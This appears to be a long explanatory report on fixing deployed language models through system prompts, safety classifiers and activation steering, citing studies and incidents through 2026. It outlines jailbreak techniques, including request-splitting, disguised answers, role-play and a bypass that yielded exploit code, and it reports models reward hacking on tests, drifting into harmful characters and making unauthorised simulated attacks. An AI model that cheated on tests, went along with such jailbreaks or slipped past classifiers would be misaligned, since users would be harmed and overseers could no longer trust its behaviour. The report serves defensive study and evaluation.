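xAI used prompts in a similar way in July 2025, soon after it released Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. Willison (2025) lists the lines that xAI added in response. They instructed Grok to reason independently of Musk's and xAI's stated beliefs, and not to search the web for information about its own identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, presumably because the first wording left a gap. A comment in the prompt said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder (2025) reported, so xAI regarded these lines as a stopgap too.

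OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Much of the increase came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy's responses as in the rest.

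The Nerdy personality's system prompt called for playful language, but this did not fully explain the mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that the reward used to train the personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. It applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit spread to answers given without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this spread to later training that reused some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins.

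OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the system prompt of Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. The instruction suppresses a habit that is still in GPT-5.5's weights, and OpenAI's changes to training can remove it only from later models.

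### A length limit that made Claude worse at programming

In April 2026, Anthropic also used the Claude Code prompt to correct its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. Among other measures, Anthropic added a line that limited the text between actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The line went live with the model on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm.

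Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse, mostly because of two earlier changes unrelated to the prompt. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one test, the length limit had lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April (Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

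The line was about length, but it affected code quality. Anthropic notes that writing more makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, so shortening its output may also have cut useful work. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt, and releases riskier changes gradually. These steps slow down prompt edits, but editing a prompt is still much faster than training a new model.

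### Speed, readability and reversal

Speed is the strongest argument for prompts. OpenAI deployed a new GPT-4o prompt within hours of deciding that the model was at fault, while even reverting to an existing older model took a day. A prompt can also supply facts that are missing from the weights. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for almost three weeks because of US export controls. Claude Opus 5 could not have learned this in training, so Anthropic described the events in the model's system prompt, as Willison records.

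People can also read a prompt, which they can't usefully do with billions of weights. xAI and Anthropic both found the harmful lines by removing text and testing again. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that outsiders could check them, but the published version had never included the lines that xAI blamed in July. Prompts also don't explain every change in behaviour. In April 2025, Grok stopped naming Musk as a major source of disinformation although, according to xAI, its prompt had not changed.

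An operator can easily undo a bad edit by restoring the old text. Easy editing also has a drawback, as in May 2025, when a single unreviewed change altered Grok's public answers. xAI then promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review.

### How reliably models follow many instructions

System prompts change some behaviours more easily than others. The New York Times asked Grok the same set of questions while xAI edited its prompts in July 2025. According to The Decoder, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the political right by 11 July, but the answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

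Models also comply less often as instructions accumulate. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,245 conversations in which a user made one to three demands about the form of the answer, such as using certain keywords a set number of times. A program checked the final reply, and the model passed only if that reply met every demand. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed most often, at 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. The researchers kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, so all of them were possible.

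Most models passed about a third as often with three demands as with one, so a model that passed 41% of single-demand tasks would pass roughly 14% of those with three. If it failed each demand independently, it would pass about 7% (0.41³), so failures seem to cluster in the same tasks. Letting a model reason before it answered helped, raising Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%.

These demands came from users, and the researchers chose them to be difficult. Models should more reliably follow a system prompt that asks for a polite tone. Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But the results suggest that an operator who adds a rule to a prompt that already has nine should check whether the model still follows the earlier ones.

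Studies differ on the effect of conversation length. Xu and colleagues found none between four and ten user turns. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations of 50 turns and found that accuracy declined, by more than 40% when a model had to follow several instructions at once and by over 9% when users added or replaced instructions along the way.

*StateWise* (2026) reports an earlier decline in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when instructions changed during the conversation. The model followed 88.7% of the current instructions at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. The researchers tried to correct this with a system prompt that required the model to list the current instructions before each answer. Its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, and it followed the instructions less well than before. Larger models would probably keep better lists, but this prompt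 could not give the model an ability its weights lacked.

An operator needs a check outside the model to enforce a rule that must hold every time. After the July posts, xAI said it had also acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it.

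## How classifiers block inputs and outputs around a model

Unlike a system prompt, a classifier works whether or not the main model follows instructions. Even if the model would answer a dangerous question, or has already started to, the classifier can stop the text from reaching the user. But classifiers are trained models too, so they miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones.

### One request through two classifiers

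Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that Anthropic built with one classifier before the main model and another after it. A request goes through these steps:

1. The input classifier scores the request for how likely it is to be harmful.
2. If the score is above a set threshold, the software blocks the request.
3. Otherwise, the main model begins its reply, one token at a time.
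4. At each new token, the output classifier scores the reply so far, predicting whether the complete reply will be harmful.
5. If that score passes its own threshold, the software stops the reply there.

Suppose the output threshold is 0.5 and the scores after four successive sentences are 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.84. The user sees the first three sentences and perhaps part of the fourth before the software stops the reply. Because the classifier scores each token, the user doesn't have to wait for the whole reply, but the software can't take back text the user has already seen. The researchers therefore trained the output classifier to recognise a harmful reply from its beginning.

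The software that stops the reply also has to work. In Anthropic's test of this system, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, which made it seem that one participant had defeated the classifiers completely.

The provider decides what happens after a block. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the software notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

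### Text classifiers and activation probes

Both classifiers in the 2025 system are separate language models that process text. A provider can use such a classifier with different main models, but running one takes extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a classifier as capable as the main model could double the cost.

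A probe is a much smaller detector that uses the main model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe only reads the activations, whereas steering changes them.

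*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computation needed to monitor a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. However, a probe fits only one model, because the same position in another model's activations can represent something different. A provider that releases new main weights will probably have to retrain the probe, but may be able to keep its text classifier.

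Probes are also awkward to train. Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe must score every token, and a harmful conversation can start innocently. Cunningham and colleagues gave the highest-scoring tokens the most weight during training, so a low score on an innocent opening carried almost no penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

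Averaging token scores over a whole conversation can hide the harmful part. If 20 harmful tokens score +5 each and 9,980 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.99, which looks harmless, even though the highest score is +5. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and one of their new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

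Kramár and colleagues developed probes that detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They also tested a system that accepted the probe's answer when its score was clearly high or low and otherwise used a language model. This did slightly better than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini, but the researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

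### How Anthropic trained and tested its 2025 classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are "constitutional" because their training starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about permitted and restricted content. In the one for chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The researchers turned these rules into training examples:

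1. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Another model filtered out any accidental refusals.
3. Software made variations by translating the examples, paraphrasing them, or adding known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.
4. A model wrote new attacks based on descriptions of existing ones.
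5. The researchers added ordinary harmless text, so that the classifiers would learn to let it through.

They tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one method that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to find one. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

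An improved version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on automatically generated jailbreak attempts, using techniques they had left out of the training data:

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak attempts | 86% | Under 5% |
| Extra refusals in ordinary use | — | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computation | — | 23.7% |

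The extra refusals amount to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Refusals rose more for harmless chemistry questions. A wider set of rules also increases refusals. The system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when it used the same improved methods with the prototype's broader constitution.

The two tests don't support a single conclusion, because people spent thousands of hours adapting their attacks to an impractical prototype, and the practical version was tested only against automated attacks.

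### The 2026 successor

Further testing of the two-classifier design exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, so the input classifier didn't detect it. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier wasn't given.

Such attacks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but two of these attacks reduced its score to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that harmed the answers less.

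The solution was an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the request. This made the classifiers use about 50% more compute, so the developers added a first stage that uses little compute, checks every conversation, and sends only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe. For suspicious conversations, the software combines the probe's score with the text classifier's, weighting them 0.55 and 0.45.

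| System | Cost relative to the earlier system | Serious jailbreaks found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found one that got the final system to answer all eight in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

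The new classifiers use 3.5% as much computation as the earlier ones. If the earlier classifiers still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new ones would add less than 1%.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the jailbreak rate for the two text classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced between one and two serious jailbreaks, so finding one does not prove improvement. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-text-classifier version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

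Comparing the refusal rates also requires care. Cunningham and colleagues compare their new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But in their own measurements, the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the version without a probe refused less often than the final one.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its classifier flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9,500 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, so about 84% of its flags would be false alarms.

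| | Total | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 49,950 | 9,940,050 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,450 flags, or about 16%, are correct. There are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so a small error rate produces more false flags than a high detection rate produces correct ones.

The provider can move the threshold, but every setting gives something up. These figures are also invented:

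| Threshold | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 2% | 100 | 199,800 | 5% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 500 | 49,950 | 16% |
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 2,000 | 4,995 | 62% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one blocks 400 more harmful requests and about 150,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 375 harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught. That might be worthwhile for a severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon, but hardly for a minor one, such as rude jokes.

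A second check improves these numbers because harmful requests are much more common among the flagged requests. If another classifier with the middle threshold's error rates checked the 59,450 flagged requests, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would confirm 9,025 harmful requests and only about 250 harmless ones. About 97% of the blocks would then be right, but 975 harmful requests would get through instead of 500. Two-stage systems therefore usually have a low threshold at the first stage.

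Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless but had a small chance of being dangerous. It accepted many false flags in exchange for this "safety margin", which means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches material in the margin rather than the most harmful material. The false flags block users' harmless requests, and many users had complained that the model was too restrictive when it first came out, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports.

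### Repairing the classifier instead of the model

A provider can change a classifier's threshold in a moment. To deal with a new kind of attack, it can generate examples, retrain the classifier on them, check the new version against harmless traffic and deploy it. The main model's weights stay the same, so earlier tests of that model remain valid, but the provider has to retest the combined system.

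In June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block a technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used the technique to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained the classifier after the suspension, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

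The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic considered the original bypass minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the classifier now gives programmers more false alarms in order to block something people could do with other models anyway. The 99% figure applies only to the one technique Anthropic had seen.

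### Abilities that remain in the model

A classifier covers the categories it was trained on. One built from a chemical-weapons constitution can't be expected to flag a request for help with fraud, so the provider has to anticipate each danger or add coverage for it later.

A classifier doesn't remove any knowledge or skill from the main model, even in the categories it covers. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

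Evaluators can also switch the safeguards off to see what a model can do without them. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked the model to complete simulated security exercises. It made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a practice company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Neither result measures what an ordinary user could do with the safeguards on, but an attacker who got past them could have access to those skills.

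As models improve, each missed request can do more harm, so a classifier that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). For Anthropic, then, adequate classifiers can be a condition of releasing a model as well as a way to fix problems after release.

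### When several barriers are better than one

The usual reply to these weaknesses is that no single barrier has to be perfect. Sharma and colleagues compare their safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but let an attack through only where the holes line up. In their test on a sample of prompts from their reward programme, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only safety training, 2% of the time with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

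How much another barrier helps depends on whether it misses the same requests. Take 10,000 harmful requests and two classifiers that each miss 5% of them:

| How the mistakes are related | Requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25 |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 250 |
| Identical | 500 |

If two classifiers make identical mistakes, the second adds computation but no protection. Two classifiers trained from the same constitution will both lack any category its writers left out, and the same disguise can hide a request from both. A bug in the software that stops flagged replies, like the one in Anthropic's test, can also defeat every classifier at once.

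Barriers that work in different ways are likely to overlap less in what they catch. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. But the researchers had trained all three on the same kind of examples, so the probe would not make up for a category missing from that training data.

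Attackers can also look for inputs that get past every layer of defense. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model of a dangerous project in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because a method that works at one step will probably work at the others. These tests therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

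An independent comparison suggests that good safeguards make universal jailbreaks much more expensive to find. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cyberattacks.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
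|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks; $58 for a method that worked in every area |

The test covered each model's safeguards together, including its training to refuse, so it doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed. FAR.AI also warns that a skilled attacker could do better than its automated tools, and that the two strongest models withstood only the attacks it tried.

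Attackers can also keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 50 tries. Real attempts are not independent. Account monitoring is a useful extra barrier, because a provider that notices repeated flags can close the account before the attacker sends a prompt that would get past the classifiers.

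### What changes when the weights are published

These safeguards depend on the provider running the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the input classifier, the output classifier or the probe, and can replace the system prompt. The developer can publish its classifiers too, but cannot make anyone use them, install an update or report suspicious requests.

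The only safeguards that come with the file are those that training built into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse, and these may be weak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also by FAR.AI, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Attackers with little skill got past its built-in safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, in areas including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. Models with more thorough safety training may resist longer, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

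A company that runs a published model for its customers can still put classifiers around it. Those classifiers protect only that company's service, and an attacker can choose another company or run the model privately.

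## How steering changes a model while it runs

Steering changes a model's activations partway through its computation, so the model produces a different reply. Turning the steering off restores the original behaviour. A classifier can block a harmful reply, but the model still produces it.

### Finding a direction

Suppose a provider wants its model to flatter users less. Researchers collect flattering and plain replies, run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer. They average the activations for each set and subtract the plain average from the flattering one. The result is a list of numbers called a direction, or steering vector.

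A real layer has thousands of activations for each token, but this example uses two. If the activations average (2.5, 0.5) for the flattering replies and (0.5, 0.5) for the plain ones, the difference is (2, 0). Researchers often scale this difference to length 1, which gives the direction (1, 0) here.

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions that represent character traits such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one from a written description of the trait.

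### Adding, switching and capping

The basic edit is:

h′ = h + a·v

- h is the list of activations for one token at the chosen layer.
- v is the direction.
- a is the strength. A positive value increases the trait and a negative value reduces it.
- h′ is the changed list, which the later layers use in place of h.

With v = (1, 0) and a = −1, steering subtracts 1 from the first number. If a first number of 3 leads to flattery, this changes (3, 1) to (2, 1), as intended. But it also changes (0, 1), from a harmless reply, to (−1, 1). That reply needed no correction, and the change might make it curt or affect something unrelated.

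Conditional steering uses a detector to decide when to make the edit. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a switch, f, to the formula:

h′ = h + f·a·v

The switch is 1 if the activations are similar enough to a separate "condition" direction, such as one for harmful requests, and 0 if they aren't. Lee and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model, using a direction for refusal. When they added the direction to every request, the model refused even to name two countries that use the euro. With the switch, it still refused to write a story romanticising suicide, but it answered the question about the euro. Its answer wrongly listed the European Union as a country.

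Capping removes only the excess above a threshold, τ:

h′ = h − max(0, h·v − τ)·v

The value h·v measures how far the activations h extend along the direction v. It is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 1), then h·v is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. If the threshold τ is 2, the excess is 1, so the software subtracts 1·v and gets (2, 1). If h is (0, 1), then h·v is 0, which is below the threshold, so the software changes nothing.

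The table adds a more extreme case and assumes that the detector makes no mistakes.

| Activations | Add −1·v always | Add −1·v if the detector fires | Cap at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), problematic | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (5, 1), worse | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1), harmless | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The cap makes a larger correction when the activations are more extreme, while the conditional edit is always the same size. Researchers can also set a floor to raise low values to a minimum. Detectors and thresholds can both be wrong, however. For example, the cap would change a harmless reply if the first number in its activations were above 2.

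### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early test on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained without labelled examples, to find millions of directions, which they called features. They had already shown that turning up one feature made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, and they then tested 29 features related to social bias and politics.

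Steering strengths between −5 and 5 changed the model's answers with little loss of general knowledge. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and the model sometimes became unusable.

Even within the range, the effects were hard to predict. Turning up a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the age-bias score by 17%. Turning up "Gender bias awareness" raised the gender-bias score by 10%, the opposite of what its name suggests, and raised the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

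Anthropic had labelled each feature by the text that activates it, but that text doesn't determine what happens when someone turns the feature up. The company concluded that steered models would need careful evaluation before deployment. In a small comparison, changing the prompt affected unrelated answers about as much as steering did.

Prompting outperformed every steering method in the original tests of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Sparse autoencoders did poorly in those tests. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result for sparse autoencoders, arguing from tests on Google's Gemma 2 that they can outperform simple baselines.

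### Subtracting persona vectors

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted persona vectors for sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) from three small open models. Steering reduced the models' scores for these traits, which originally ranged from 4% to 34%, to below 6% in all cases. Coherence scores stayed above 89%, except when strong steering against hallucination reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 40%.

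The main experiment tested a different use, in which developers add the vector while retraining a model on data that would teach it the trait, to keep the trait out of the new weights. The method applies during retraining rather than to fixed weights, but the results show how easily a test of general ability can miss a side effect. On Qwen2.5 7B, adding the hallucination vector during retraining reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the general-knowledge score stayed at about 70%.

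That side effect was welcome, though it may have mostly undone damage from the retraining data. The sycophancy vector had an unwelcome side effect on Llama, where harmful requests succeeded 11.9% of the time instead of 8.2%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller change could be noise.

### The Assistant Axis

Chatbots normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can slip into other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that measures this shift. They recorded activations from three open models answering questions normally and while playing up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

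Many jailbreaks work by giving the model a harmful character to play. The ones Lu and colleagues used succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Models also drifted from the assistant character without a jailbreak, particularly when simulated users were distressed or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

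Adding the Assistant direction made the models more resistant to these jailbreaks, usually without making them refuse. When a prompt told Llama to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, the unsteered model suggested vandalism and the steered one suggested boycotts. A classifier could have blocked the suggestion of vandalism but not replaced it with a milder one.

Lu and colleagues then tried a gentler edit that set a minimum value along the axis, so it changed only activations that had moved too far from the assistant character. They applied it at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The edit cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

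That is a large improvement, but a jailbreak that used to work 70% of the time would still work 28% of the time. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new tests.

### Cheating on programming tests

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tried to stop Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on programming tasks. They gave it tasks with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into its code. They found a steering direction by comparing passages where the model decided to cheat with passages where it declined to.

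They also optimised a second direction to make statements of honest intent more likely, and tried a prompt with rules against cheating. The table shows some of their settings; a lower cap is stricter.

| Method | Cheated on impossible tasks | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Add the direction with strength −6 | 0% | 77% |
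| Add the optimised direction with strength 16 | 0% | 82% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

Each percentage comes from only 60 runs, so the differences among the last five rows are too small to rank the methods. All of them clearly reduced cheating. Capping didn't preserve ability better here, even though it changes fewer activations, which is supposed to help.

The prompt did about as well as steering and is much simpler to use, but Meek and colleagues argue that it is easier to defeat. When they added a sentence to the user's message telling the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests, most of the prompt's benefit disappeared. Steering may well be harder to defeat, since it doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction, but they did not try that sentence on a steered model.

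### Why one direction changes several behaviours

A direction captures every consistent difference between the two sets of examples, including differences the researchers didn't intend. If the flattering replies are also longer, subtracting the direction may make the model's answers shorter as well as less flattering. Meek and colleagues found that the model they studied tended to decline to cheat just before it submitted its work, so steering it away from cheating also pushed it towards finishing.

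Side effects are common even when researchers choose their examples carefully. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three small models and found that steering one changed roughly 22 to 33 of the others. Much of the change followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse.

Ong and colleagues found that checking whether a new direction resembles one for something important, such as refusal, is a poor way to predict side effects. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict these opposite effects. Estimating how an edit would affect later layers worked better. For the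 side effects the researchers flagged as important, this method correctly predicted an increase or a decrease 68–78% of the time.

Steering more often harms than improves safety-related behaviour other than its target. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports 990 measurements of these side effects, of which 515 showed harm, 343 showed benefit and 132 showed no change. The harmful changes also tended to be larger, making up 84.3% of the total when each change is squared to give large ones more weight.

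### Why strong edits damage output

Training adjusts a model's later layers to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that a small edit keeps the activations close to this normal region, while a large one pushes them outside it, where the later layers no longer process them properly. In the two-number example, a strength of −10 would turn (3, 1) into (−7, 1). If the first number had never been below −2 during training, the later layers would not have been trained on such a value.

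This would explain why Claude 3 Sonnet became unusable at extreme strengths. It also suggests a safeguard of testing general ability and no longer increasing the strength when the scores drop. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried this with seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion weights. One version of the rule allowed a loss of at most 3 percentage points on any of three general tests.

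The rule protected the tested abilities fairly well, but not others. Accuracy on mathematics questions outside the rule fell by an average of 10.24 points. The test had only 64 questions, and the decline was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, so the damage to any one model is uncertain.

Raj also found that success on multiple-choice questions didn't always carry over to free writing. Steering towards hallucination and steering against it both slightly increased it in written answers, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect on the intended behaviour, which suggests the chosen directions were not arbitrary.

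### Making smaller and rarer edits

Researchers have responded to these problems by restricting their edits. Capping and conditional steering limit when an edit happens, and *GAPS* (2026) also limits which activations are edited. It changes an activation only if that activation helps distinguish unwanted text from acceptable text and its current value looks more typical of unwanted text. Under the same limit on how much ability the model could lose, an existing steering method alone reduced toxic output from Gemma 3 from 6.52% to 3.52%, while combining it with GAPS reduced it to 0.48%.

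Li and Kasneci (2026) found in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that much of the harm to safety came from one component of a steering vector, which contributed little to the intended change. When they removed that component, the model again refused harmful requests more reliably, and most of the intended effect remained.

With these methods, steering doesn't have to alter every reply. They take more preparation, though, because someone has to choose the threshold, train the detector or find the harmful component, and then check the result on requests that weren't used to set it up.

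### Moving to another model, task or language

Like a probe, a direction fits only the model it came from. The best layers at which to apply it also vary by model. Raj got the strongest effects at layers 11–13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, but at layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. A provider that releases new weights will therefore probably need to find new directions and choose new settings.

Braun (2026) found that steering can also have different effects on different inputs to the same model, and that it is unreliable for many behaviours. It is more reliable when the pairs of examples used to find the steering direction all differ in a similar way.

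Some directions carry over to new tasks. Meek and colleagues applied a direction derived from programming to ordinary written tasks, where it reduced cheating from 42% to 28%. They first had to choose a new steering strength because the activations were distributed differently.

The Assistant Axis also varies by language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted it from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical direction, the Spanish axis scored 0.911 against the English one, and the Swahili axis scored only 0.378.

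Yoo and colleagues then checked the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English. The model's average activations for ordinary English answers were above the floor, so it wouldn't change them. In all 30 other languages, the average was below it. An edit meant for unusual situations would therefore affect ordinary conversations in those languages, with the largest changes in the languages with the least text online. This inference is based on average activations, which don't show whether the replies would get worse.

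### Demonstrations and deployed products

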